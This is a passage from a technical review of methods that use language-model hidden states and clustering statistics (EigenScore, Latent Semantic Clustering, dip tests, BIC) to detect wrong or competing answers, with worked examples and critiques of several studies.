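The 2024 tests used three Meta models that are now old, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B. Of the four datasets, CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from what it learned in training. An answer counted as correct if a separate text model rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.9 or higher. The AUROCs for LLaMA-7B were as follows.

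| Dataset | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

Perplexity here is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in one answer, and length-normalised entropy averages this quantity over the ten samples. Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of the answers overlaps. Over all three models and four datasets, EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.765 to 0.838. Its advantage disappeared on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. Hidden states have less to add when answers are this simple, and such answers also most resemble the Myanmar example.

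Performance rose with the number of samples up to about 15 and then levelled off. The middle layers worked best, and using the last token worked better than averaging over all tokens. Computing the score took about 0.06 seconds per question, which is negligible compared with the time taken to generate the answers.

Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 from only the five most likely tokens at each step. These settings suppress minority answers, so a study of competing answers would do better to sample at temperature 1, although EigenScore's AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell sharply at temperatures above 1.

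### Feature clipping

No spread score can detect an error that the model repeats ten times. Chen and colleagues tried to address this with feature clipping, which limits extreme values in the second-to-last layer while the model generates text. For each coordinate, they kept the values from 3,000 recent tokens and set limits at the top and bottom 0.2%. They then replaced any new value beyond a limit with the limit itself.

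Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC only slightly with LLaMA-7B, from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA and from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions. It also improved other measures, raising lexical similarity on CoQA from 0.748 to 0.766. The main comparison above applies clipping only to EigenScore, which inflates its lead on CoQA. The reported lead over lexical similarity is 0.056, but it falls to 0.045 when neither score is clipped and 0.038 when both are.

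Clipping changes EigenScore by changing the answers the model samples. It is applied at the second-to-last layer, so it alters the next-token probabilities but has no direct effect on the hidden states used for EigenScore, which come from the earlier middle layer. Without clipping, LLaMA-7B answered "California" ten times when asked for the top five wine-producing states. With clipping, five answers named California, two Washington, two New York and one Michigan. When the model was asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky", clipping changed one of ten "Freddie Mercury" answers to "Claire Torry", nearly the correct name, Clare Torry. The score still stayed below the cut-off.

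In a third example, LLaMA-7B named Edward Kenway all ten times as the player's character in the video game *Assassin's Creed 4*. After clipping, it answered Edward Kenway four times, Connor four times and two other names once each. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the dataset's reference answer is "third-person perspective". But Edward Kenway is the game's main character, so clipping made the model appear to have competing answers when its original ten answers were all correct. Leaving clipping off is therefore better for testing whether the original model has competing answers.

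### Latent Semantic Clustering

Lee and colleagues sort the answers into groups directly. Their method, Latent Semantic Clustering, also uses the hidden activation of each answer's last token at an intermediate layer, and has four steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of hidden states, $a_{mn}=h_m\cdot h_n/(\lVert h_m\rVert\lVert h_n\rVert)$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
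2. Treat the answers as a network in which $a_{mn}$ is the strength of the link between answers $m$ and $n$, and form its normalised Laplacian, $L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. $A$ is the matrix of similarities, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $A$.
3. Count the eigenvalues of $L$ below a threshold $\tau$. This count is the number of groups, $k$.
4. Describe each answer by its entries in the first $k$ eigenvectors and sort the answers with $k$-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.

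The third step relies on the theorem that if a network has exactly $k$ connected parts with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues of $L$ are 0. Hidden states are almost never perpendicular, so in practice every answer has some link to every other and only one eigenvalue is 0. The threshold sets how small each other eigenvalue must be to count as a further group.

For two equal groups with similarity 1 within each group and $s$ between them, the second eigenvalue follows in a few lines. With five answers per group, each row of $A$ sums to $5(1+s)$. The two largest eigenvalues of $A$ are $5(1+s)$ and $5(1-s)$. Dividing by the row sum and subtracting from 1 gives 0 for the first and

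$$\lambda_2=1-\frac{1-s}{1+s}=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

for the second. The other eight eigenvalues are 1. The second eigenvector is positive for one group and negative for the other, which makes the sorting in step 4 easy.

| Ten candidate answers | Eigenvalues between 0 and 1 at $s=0.2$ | At $s=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Naypyidaw | none | none |
| Five Naypyidaw, five Yangon | one at 0.33 | one at 0.95 |
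| Nine Naypyidaw, one Yangon | one at 0.66 | one at 0.98 |
| Ten different cities | nine at 0.71 | nine at 0.99 |

The method detects an even split more easily than a single stray answer because the even split produces a smaller eigenvalue. EigenScore hardly distinguishes the two. At $s=0.2$, a low threshold of $\tau=0.5$ gives two groups for the even split but only one for ten different cities. To count the groups correctly in all four cases, $\tau$ must lie between 0.71 and 1 at $s=0.2$, and between 0.99 and 1 at $s=0.9$.

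Variation in wording narrows the second range further. If answers that name the same city have a similarity of 0.95 and answers that name different cities have 0.9, the tie's second eigenvalue is 0.968 and the remaining eight are 0.995. A threshold of 0.9, which would work well at $s=0.2$, would miss this split.

Lee and colleagues chose $\tau$ separately for each task, using 100 validation examples. They then used the groups to compute semantic entropy and tested how well it detected wrong answers. The table compares their groups with those from the text-based DeBERTa procedure, using the version of semantic entropy that only counts answers. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions.

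| Model | Dataset | AUROC, text groups | AUROC, hidden-state groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | BioASQ | 0.834 | 0.865 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | SQuAD | 0.729 | 0.762 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.784 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | BioASQ | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SQuAD | 0.752 | 0.758 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.816 |

The hidden-state groups did better than the text-based procedure in five of six comparisons, mostly by a small margin, but they also had a tuned threshold, which the text-based procedure lacked. A threshold tuned this way may not recover the true number of different answers, because a wrong count can still rank wrong answers above right ones.

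Lee and colleagues tested the groups directly on the mathematics steps from their timing comparison, which were first sub-questions that Llama3-8B-Instruct generated for GSM8K problems. The larger Llama3-70B-Instruct labelled which pairs meant the same thing, and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) measured how well each method agreed with those labels. Latent Semantic Clustering scored 0.879, and the best of three sentence-embedding models scored 0.733. DeBERTa scored 0.690 with the problem text and 0.437 without it.

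A stronger alternative in this test was to run the problem and sub-questions through a second model, Mistral-7B. Grouping by its hidden states gave an F1 score of 0.842 but took 4.9 seconds and 20 gigabytes of memory. The hidden states of the model that wrote the text were somewhat more useful here and required much less time and memory.

The choice of grouping algorithm mattered less than the choice of hidden states. Two other algorithms, agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN, scored 0.866 and 0.868 on the same hidden states after their settings were tuned. Plain $k$-means, with the number of groups chosen by a common rule of thumb, scored only 0.739, so choosing the number of groups may be the harder part of the task.

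Intermediate and late layers gave better groups than early ones. On BioASQ, layer 16 of 32 in Llama3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.865. Adding the hidden state from layer 8 raised it to 0.868, while adding the one from the last layer lowered it to 0.864. These differences are too small to favour any combination. The gain over grouping by text was larger in the 70B model than in Llama3.2-1B, where the two methods were about equal.

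None of these tests checks whether the groups match plain rival answers such as Naypyidaw and Yangon. The GSM8K test comes closest, but its texts are full sentences, and a judge from the same model family supplied the labels.

### The component that all answers share

The threshold depends heavily on the similarity $s$ between different answers, which is often high for reasons unrelated to their meaning. All ten answers follow the same prompt, and their last tokens play a similar role in the text. A few coordinates may also be very large regardless of the text, which is why Rana rescaled the hidden states before measuring distances.

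Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a common vector and a part specific to the answer, and all these vectors are perpendicular. If the common vector is half as long as the specific part, two different answers have a cosine similarity of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If it is three times as long, the similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. The two values of $s$ in the table above could therefore describe the same disagreement with different amounts of shared content.

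Chen and colleagues' eigenvalues indicate that the shared part can be large. For the question with answers of Welch, McCarthy and Stalin, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 77% of the total. It would account for 50% if the answers formed perpendicular groups of five, four and one. For a question about where the body absorbs iron, the largest eigenvalue still accounts for 76%, even though the ten answers have seven different wordings.

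Mean-centring removes the common vector by subtracting the average of the ten hidden states from each of them. If $a$ and $b$ are the parts specific to each answer, the five-to-five split leaves five copies of $(a-b)/2$ and five of $(b-a)/2$. The cosine similarity is then 1 within each group and −1 between them, whatever $s$ was before.

Mean-centring creates a different problem when there is only one answer. The average of ten paraphrases contains both the common vector and their shared meaning, so subtracting it leaves only differences in wording. If those differences are perpendicular and equally long, each pair of centred vectors has a cosine similarity of −1/9, the same as for ten different cities. Only length would distinguish the two cases, because the differences between paraphrases are much smaller, and cosine similarity ignores length.

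The negative values can also make the Laplacian impossible to compute over the real numbers. In the centred tie, each row of $A$ contains five entries of 1 and five of −1, so it sums to 0 and $D^{-1/2}$ doesn't exist. In the nine-to-one split, the stray answer's row sums to −8, which has no real square root. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by using the hidden states without mean-centring.

Replacing negative similarities with 0 fixes the tie and the nine-to-one split, giving two separate groups in both. But it also removes every link between the ten paraphrases, which produces ten groups. Alternatively, each similarity $a$ can be replaced with $(1+a)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1. The tie again gives two separate groups, and the paraphrases give nine eigenvalues at 0.89, so any threshold below that correctly finds one group. But the same threshold would also find one group when the ten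 answers are ten different cities.

It may be safer to subtract an average computed from answers to many other questions. This removes what the model's answers generally have in common but keeps the meaning that ten paraphrases share, so they remain similar to one another. It also leaves in whatever is specific to the question. Keeping the lengths of the centred vectors is also useful, because a tiny spread then still looks tiny. With any method, a grouping algorithm can divide points that have no real gap between them, so the groups need a separate test.

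### Grouping by text and weighing by activations

A hybrid method avoids the problem of finding groups in hidden states. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, group responses by their final answer and use the activations only to weigh the groups. Their aim is to choose the best answer when responses disagree. The score of answer $a$ is

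$$V_a=\lambda C_a+(1-\lambda)F_a,$$

where $F_a$ is the share of responses that gave $a$, and $C_a$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of those responses. The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and 0 amounts to a majority vote. The reasoning behind $C_a$ is that responses which reach an answer with similar activations are more likely to reflect one sound line of thought.

In the Myanmar tie, both answers have a share of 0.5. If the Naypyidaw responses had an average similarity of 0.95 and the Yangon responses 0.90, then at $\lambda=0.4$ the scores would be 0.68 and 0.66, and Naypyidaw would win. The formula measures how similar the responses within each group are, but not how similar the two groups are to each other.

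The tests used four models from Meta and Google, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model produced 6 or 12 responses with written reasoning, some from the same prompt and some from prompts with different instructions. The researchers took the hidden state just before the model wrote its chosen letter, where the immediately preceding words are much the same in every response. They reported accuracy only on questions where the responses disagreed, so this is one of the few studies to focus on competing answers.

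| Model | Majority vote | Gain from text similarity | Gain from hidden states | Gain from sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | 1.06 | 1.84 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.7% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.6% | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.3% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The gains are in percentage points. The text version replaces $C_a$ with the average probability, estimated by a separate model, that one response implies another. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a hidden state into a list of more than 10,000 numbers, only about 100 of them nonzero. Each nonzero number is meant to correspond to a recognisable concept.

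Hidden states beat the text version on average in every model, but by less than one percentage point. Part of the gain over a majority vote may come from how ties are broken. When two answers tied, Jiang and colleagues' majority vote took the last one, so any informative tie-breaker would improve on it. With 12 responses split seven to five and $\lambda=0.4$, the smaller group would win only if its average similarity were at least 0.25 higher, which is unlikely if all the similarities are close to 1. The gains were also clearer with 6 responses than with 12, as one would expect if ties matter.

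A second test looked at questions where 12 responses split six to six or seven to five between two answers. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged which group reasoned more coherently. It chose the group with the more similar sparse features in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It chose the group with the more similar raw hidden states in only 45% to 73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Similar sparse features may indicate that responses rely on the same concepts, but the sparse-feature and hidden-state versions of the method improved accuracy by almost the same amount.

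Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a model is confidently wrong, since several responses may reach the same mistake in the same way. The best value of $\lambda$ also varied with the model and dataset. They tuned both $\lambda$ and the layer on half of the questions.

### Groups built from past solutions

Some studies use the word "clustering" for groups that span different questions. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the hidden states of many past solutions into one centroid for success and one for failure, then classifies a new solution by the nearer centroid. The past solutions are already labeled right or wrong, so no algorithm has to discover the groups.

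For each solution, the method subtracts the hidden state at the start of the model's written reasoning from the hidden state at the end, at every layer. This removes some of what the prompt contributes. Averaging these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems gives a centroid for each group. The distance from a new solution to a centroid is the straight-line distance at each layer, averaged over layers.

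On problems from AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, the method correctly classified 80.9% of solutions by Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Since 45% of those solutions were correct, always answering "incorrect" would have scored 55%, so the centroids carried considerable information. The method scored 81.1% on solutions by a stronger model, Polaris-4B, but 79.2% of those were correct, so always answering "correct" would have done almost as well.

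Liang and colleagues also used the distance to the success centroid to rank 64 solutions per problem. For Nemotron, a majority vote over all 64 solutions correctly answered 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, and a vote over the 16 best-ranked solutions correctly answered 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of only 30. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting over the 16 best-ranked solutions did not improve Nemotron's accuracy but raised Polaris's from 56.6% to 59.6%.

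The centroids were further apart in deeper layers, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a stronger signal of correctness there. But hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude with depth, which increases the straight-line distance between centroids even if the groups overlap just as much. A ratio of that distance to the scatter within each group, like the one Rana used, would be better evidence of separation.

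CLUE could help choose between Naypyidaw and Yangon, because one is right and the other wrong, but it isn't designed to detect that a model has two answers. "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" are both correct answers to the English Civil War question, so both should fall near the success centroid. Two different mistakes should likewise both fall near the failure centroid.

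## Testing whether there is one group or several

A clustering algorithm can divide data that has no separate groups, so its output alone is not evidence that groups exist. When set to find two groups, *k*-means returns two, whether the ten candidate answers split evenly between Naypyidaw and Yangon or all name Naypyidaw in different words. Latent Semantic Clustering can return a single group, but whether it does depends on a threshold that someone has chosen. Showing that there are competing answers requires measuring the gap between groups and comparing it with the gap that the same procedure produces when there is only one group.

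"Two groups" can mean that the data come from two sources, each with its own average, or that their distribution has two peaks (bimodality). Two sources don't always produce two peaks. For example, two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into one peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart.

### A bell curve cut in half

Suppose each answer has a single number, such as its position along a line through the space of hidden states, and these numbers follow one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *K*-means with two groups splits the curve at its mean. The upper half averages √(2/π) = 0.80 and the lower half −0.80, so the averages are 1.60 apart. Each half has a standard deviation of only √(1 − 2/π) = 0.60, because it excludes the values on the other side of the mean.

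Ashman's D, a measure of separation from astronomy, divides the gap between two averages by the typical scatter within the groups:

$$D=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

Values above 2 usually count as a clean separation. The two halves of the bell curve give 1.60/0.60 = 2.65, although there is only one group. The threshold makes sense for two overlapping curves fitted to the data, but not for halves made by a cut, which cannot overlap.

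Two common scores for clusterings have the same problem. The silhouette compares $a_i$, the average distance from answer $i$ to the other members of its group, with $b_i$, its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and researchers average it over all answers. The Davies–Bouldin index uses $S_i$, the average distance from the members of group $i$ to their centre, and $M_{ij}$, the distance between two centres:

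$$DB=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}}.$$

A single bell curve split in half has an average silhouette of about 0.55, and values above 0.5 are often taken as a sign of reasonable structure. Its Davies–Bouldin index, where lower values mean better separation, is 0.60, the same as for two separate bell curves 2.65 standard deviations apart. Neither score is defined for a single group, so neither can be used to choose one group over two.

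When there are many dimensions, both scores can also miss real groups. For example, two large groups might have averages 10 standard deviations apart along one direction, with independent scatter of one standard deviation in each of 1,536 coordinates. The groups don't overlap along that direction, but the typical distance between two members of the same group is √3,072 = 55.4, and between members of different groups it is √3,172 = 56.3. The combined scatter in the other coordinates is much larger than the gap, so the silhouette is only 0.016 and the Davies–Bouldin index is about 7.8.

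### Measures that need no grouping

Some statistics avoid the cut by looking at the shape of the whole distribution. The bimodality coefficient, which Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, reviewed as a measure of political division, is

$$BC=\frac{\gamma^2+1}{\kappa}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the skewness, which measures asymmetry, and $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has heavy tails. A uniform distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, so its coefficient is 5/9 (about 0.555), and researchers treat higher values as a sign of two or more peaks. But an exponential distribution, which has only one peak, also scores 5/9, because its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9. In simulations by Di Martino and colleagues, the coefficient classed a steadily falling distribution as strongly bimodal. The coefficient can also miss real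 peaks. A mixture of two equal bell curves has two peaks once their centers are more than 2 standard deviations apart, but it doesn't reach 5/9 until they are about 3.7 apart.

Hartigan's dip test makes no assumption about the shape of the peaks. It starts from $F_N(x)$, the share of the $N$ values that are at or below $x$. For a distribution with one peak, the curve of this share gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between $F_N$ and the closest curve $G$ of that kind:

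$$\text{Dip}(F_N)=\min_{G}\,\max_x\,|F_N(x)-G(x)|.$$

To judge significance, the test compares the data's dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the single-peaked case that is hardest to tell from two peaks. False alarms are therefore rare when the data follow a bell curve, but the test cannot detect two sources that merge into one peak.

The third approach fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) and then a mixture of two, and compares them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

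$$\text{BIC}=p\ln n-2\ln\hat L,$$

where $\hat L$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach, $p$ its number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of values. The model with the lower BIC wins. On a line, one Gaussian has two parameters and a mixture of two has five, so the mixture must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 ln $n$. The comparison can detect two overlapping sources, but its only alternative to two Gaussians is one Gaussian. It will therefore choose two for a large sample from almost any skewed or heavy-tailed distribution.

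The table shows how these measures behave in very large samples. The Ashman's D column uses the two groups formed by splitting each distribution at its mean.

| Distribution | Peaks | D after the cut | Bimodality coefficient | Dip test | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 1 | 2.65 | 0.33 | one peak | one Gaussian |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.15 | 0.56 | one peak | two Gaussians |
| Two equal bell curves, 1.5 standard deviations apart | 1 | 2.76 | 0.36 | one peak | two Gaussians |
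| Two equal bell curves, 3 standard deviations apart | 2 | 3.44 | 0.49 | more than one | two Gaussians |

D exceeds 2 in every row, and the bimodality coefficient is highest for a distribution with one peak. Only the dip test gets the number of peaks right each time.

### How the tests perform on simulated data

The dip shrinks as the sample grows, so a value of 0.1 may be significant in a large sample and unremarkable in a small one. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, put the statistic on a common scale:

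$$Z_N=\frac{\text{Dip}(F_N)-\mu_N}{\sigma_N},$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in 20,000 uniform samples of size $N$. A single cut-off of 1.85 then stands in for the usual 5% significance level at any sample size from 20 up. In 1,120,000 simulated samples, this rule and the original test disagreed only 110 times.

In samples of 20 to 50 values, the Z-Dip flagged as having more than one group 0.3% of samples from one bell curve, 97.1% from two bell curves with a 70–30 split, and 99.4% from two with an even split. The two curves were 8 standard deviations apart in the uneven case and 12 in the even one, so these detection rates apply to very wide gaps. In very large samples, even a negligible second bump becomes statistically significant, so Di Martino and colleagues average the score over random subsets of 100 values.

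The dip test did much worse in van Rooyen's *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026). The paper audits a test from brain research for whether responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or jump between two states. To see how such a test would perform on a language model, van Rooyen simulated the output of a linear probe on texts containing different numbers of clues about a concept. The output varied smoothly in 12,000 datasets and came from two states in 600.

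| Method | Smooth datasets wrongly classed as two-state | Two-state datasets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0 of 12,000 | 18 of 600 |
| One against two Gaussians by BIC | 5,577 of 12,000 | 412 of 600 |
| Audited procedure | 0 of 12,000 | 599 of 600 |

The dip test detected 3% of the two-state datasets, even though each level of clues had 1,536 values, probably because the two states overlapped. In a companion set of simulated brain recordings, the states were about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the dip test never detected both. BIC detected 69% of the two-state datasets but also chose two Gaussians for 46% of the smooth ones, so its result was weak evidence either way.

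The audited procedure fits several smooth models and several two-state models to most of the concepts, then compares how well they predict the remaining concepts. Its near-perfect result overstates how well it works, because the simulated data came from the same families of models that it fits. Its uncertainty intervals were also too narrow in six of the twelve smooth settings. Van Rooyen therefore considers it unready for a confirmatory study.

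Some of the false alarms arose because concepts differed in how many clues they needed. At a middle level, the values split into concepts already past their threshold and concepts still below it. At the widest spread of thresholds, the models carried over from the brain test detected two states in 651 of 1,000 smooth datasets. The same problem can affect any study that pools hidden states from many questions. A language model that always answers one question "yes" and another "no" would produce two groups in the pooled data, although neither question has competing answers, so each question needs its own test.

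### Ten answers in 1,536 dimensions

Ten candidate answers are few even for a test on a single line. Di Martino and colleagues give a version of the bimodality coefficient for small samples,

$$BC=\frac{g^2+1}{k+\dfrac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}},$$

with $g$ the sample's skewness and $k$ its excess kurtosis, both corrected for bias. For ten answers the results are odd.

| Ten answers on a line | Bimodality coefficient | Dip |
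|---|---|---|
| Five at one point, five at another | 0.566 | 0.25 |
| Nine at one point, one at another | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.319 | 0.05 |

A perfect tie barely passes the threshold of 0.555, and any scatter within the groups could push it below. A single stray answer scores far higher. The dip works better, since for ten values it can only range from 0.05 to 0.25. But this means that the dip test can't distinguish a stray answer from an even spread. The Z-Dip cut-off doesn't help either, because it is calibrated only for 20 or more values.

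The greater difficulty is the number of dimensions. Give each of ten differently worded answers an arbitrary label $y_i$, either 1 or −1, and look for a direction $w$ that satisfies

$$w\cdot h_i=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,10.$$

These ten equations in 1,536 unknowns have a solution whenever none of the ten hidden states is a weighted sum of the others. The plane $w\cdot h=0$ then separates the two labels perfectly. This works for all 511 ways of dividing ten answers into two groups, including those that mix Naypyidaw and Yangon at random. The answers fall on exactly two points along $w$, so Ashman's D is infinite, and the dip is at its maximum of 0.25 if the labels are split five to five. A probe that perfectly separates the ten answers it was trained on is therefore no evidence that the answers form two groups.

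The line between two group averages is a less contrived direction, but it can also make one group look like two. Suppose the ten hidden states come from one round cloud with the same standard deviation σ in all 1,536 coordinates, and someone splits them arbitrarily into two groups of five. As with Akarlar's groups of six runs, noise alone puts the group averages far apart. The distance here is about σ√((1/5 + 1/5) × 1,536) = 24.8σ, while the scatter of each group along the line is still about σ, so D is about 25. Real hidden states vary mostly in far fewer directions, but even with only 30 directions of equal variance, D would be about 3.5.

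Fitting Gaussians directly to the hidden states isn't an option either, because a single Gaussian in 1,536 dimensions has 1,181,952 parameters, counting its mean and covariance matrix. Most analyses therefore project the hidden states onto a few directions first, but the choice of directions can create the gap that the test then measures. Even in one dimension, the likelihood of a two-Gaussian mixture grows without limit as one component shrinks onto a single answer, so the fit needs a minimum width for each component.

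### Simulating a single group

The remedy is to find out what the whole analysis returns when there is only one group.

1. Fix every choice before looking at the results, including the token, the layer, any centring, the projection, the clustering algorithm and the final statistic, such as Ashman's D. Then run the analysis on the real answers.
2. Simulate the same number of hidden states from a single multivariate Gaussian whose covariance matches that of real hidden states.
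3. Run every step again on the simulated states, including the projection and the clustering.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times, and count the simulations $b$ in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data. The *p*-value is $(1+b)/1{,}000$.

The D of 2.65 from a halved bell curve no longer causes a false alarm, because the simulations contain halved bell curves too. The same applies to the D of 25. If the analysis picks the best of 28 layers, each simulation must cover all 28 jointly and pick the best one. Keeping the real projection or the real group labels and simulating only the last step would bring back the original error.

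Matching the covariance is hard with only ten answers. Ten states vary in at most nine directions, so states simulated from the covariance of those ten states fill only nine dimensions. In the round cloud above, an arbitrary even split gives a D of about 25 for the real states but about 2 for states simulated this way. Choosing the split by clustering would raise the simulated value, but usually to well below 25, so the test would find two groups in data that has one.

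It is better to estimate the covariance from other questions that the model answers consistently. Subtracting each question's average hidden state leaves only variation in wording, which can be pooled across questions. Two hundred questions with ten answers each provide 1,800 independent differences, more than the 1,536 dimensions. The simulated states also need rescaling to match the overall spread of the hidden states for the question under test. Otherwise, a wide spread could produce a low *p*-value even when the answers form a single group.

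Sampling more answers allows a simpler test. With 200 answers, we can use half to find the groups and the line between their averages, then project the other half onto that line and apply a dip test. Because the second half played no part in choosing the line, its projections follow an ordinary bell curve if the answers form a single Gaussian group. This requires generating twenty times as many answers as in the Myanmar example.

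A low *p*-value from the simulation means only that one Gaussian describes the states badly, which a single skewed group could also cause. One safeguard is to run the full procedure on data of known type, as van Rooyen does. For hidden states, the one-group data could be ten paraphrases of one answer, and the two-group data could be five paraphrases each of two answers. Repeating this over many questions would measure both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate on real activations. Without this check, the number of flagged questions is hard to interpret, since a test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 questions that each had only one group.

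### The two clusters of the "Artificial Hivemind"

A plot can easily suggest two groups, as a dispute over text generated by language models shows. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The evidence was a plot of the responses on two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

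*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. Both studies used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from finished text, rather than hidden states of the models that wrote the responses. The dispute is therefore about how to find groups, and it provides no direct evidence about activations. The responses also came from many models, whereas candidate answers come from a single model.

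In the new data, the first two components held only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so a plot of them leaves out most of the variation. Reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components. This alone doesn't refute the claim of two clusters, because even a wide gap between groups can account for little of the variance. In the earlier example of two groups 10 standard deviations apart in 1,536 dimensions, the gap accounts for less than 2%. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise say that their result rules out only tight clusters.

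They also counted clusters in the embeddings with three kinds of algorithm. The first fits mixtures of groups on a sphere and uses BIC to choose the number of groups. The second, HDBSCAN, groups points in dense regions and leaves other points unassigned. The third, like Latent Semantic Clustering, uses the eigenvalues of a network of similarities. In the table below, the second column covers the 12 topics, and the third covers 2,150 responses about time that the original researchers shared.

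| Algorithm | New responses | Original researchers' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture models chosen by BIC, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Eigenvalues of a similarity network | 4–23 | 4 |

None of these counts is two, but they vary too widely to establish the right number. The paper acknowledges that BIC can split groups too finely in high dimensions. With coarser settings, HDBSCAN and the network method each found exactly two clusters in the original responses. An analyst could probably get a particular count by choosing the algorithm and settings to fit.

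The most convincing evidence came from reading the responses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 labelled what each one compared time to. In the new responses about time, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. (Some responses offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) In the original researchers' data, a river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones.

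The effective number of ideas, which is $e$ raised to the entropy, would have been misleading here on its own. Among the new responses with just one metaphor it was 1.86, close to the 2 that two equally common ideas would give. But 85.1% of these responses used the river, and the rest were spread over many rare alternatives. The share of responses using each metaphor distinguishes this pattern from two competing ideas.

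### Real groups that have nothing to do with the answer

A sound test can show that the hidden states form groups, but the groups may not correspond to different answers. In the simplest case, five candidate answers read "Naypyidaw" and five read "It's Naypyidaw", so the final hidden states fall on two points, apart from rounding. The dip is at its maximum even though both wordings give the same answer.

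Length and formatting can have a similar effect. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) examines how often 105 language models give the same answer to requests such as "Name a tree". In a pilot with free-form answers, Baidu's ernie-4.5 was the clearest outlier in the spread of text embeddings, but inspection showed that the distance came from its wordiness and formatting. When every model had to answer in one word, ernie-4.5 was in the more conformist half and gave no answer unique to it.

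The pilot compared texts from different models, but hidden states also depend on wording, so candidate answers of very different lengths could separate because they are worded differently. Asking for one-word answers removes most of this variation, but it can occasionally change the answer. Parikh found that "oak" led the answers for trees 94% of the time with the one-word limit and 95% without it. For painters, however, the most common answer was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

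The framing of a question can also create groups. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same multiple-choice questions with two different instructions, one asking for the correct option and the other for the incorrect ones. They added a meaningless token at the end of each prompt and compared that token's hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states from the two framings were mixed in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less so near the output. When the researchers shuffled the framing labels, the measured separation stayed low at every layer.

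Qwen's accuracy on one of the two question sets was almost identical under the two framings (65.5% and 65.4%), so the separation did not come from one framing producing right answers and the other wrong ones. In preliminary tests, Chinese and English instructions were distinguishable in layers from shallow to deep. Instructions to answer directly and instructions to reason first were most distinguishable in the middle and late layers.

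This is a problem for studies that collect candidate answers by rephrasing the question, because any groups may reflect the phrasing. The effect is also strong in the middle layers, where many methods read the hidden states. Sampling every answer from one fixed prompt avoids the problem. A study that needs several prompts can subtract each prompt's average hidden state, provided each prompt has produced both answers about equally often. If one prompt mostly produced "Naypyidaw" and another mostly "Yangon", the subtraction would also remove much of the difference between the answers.

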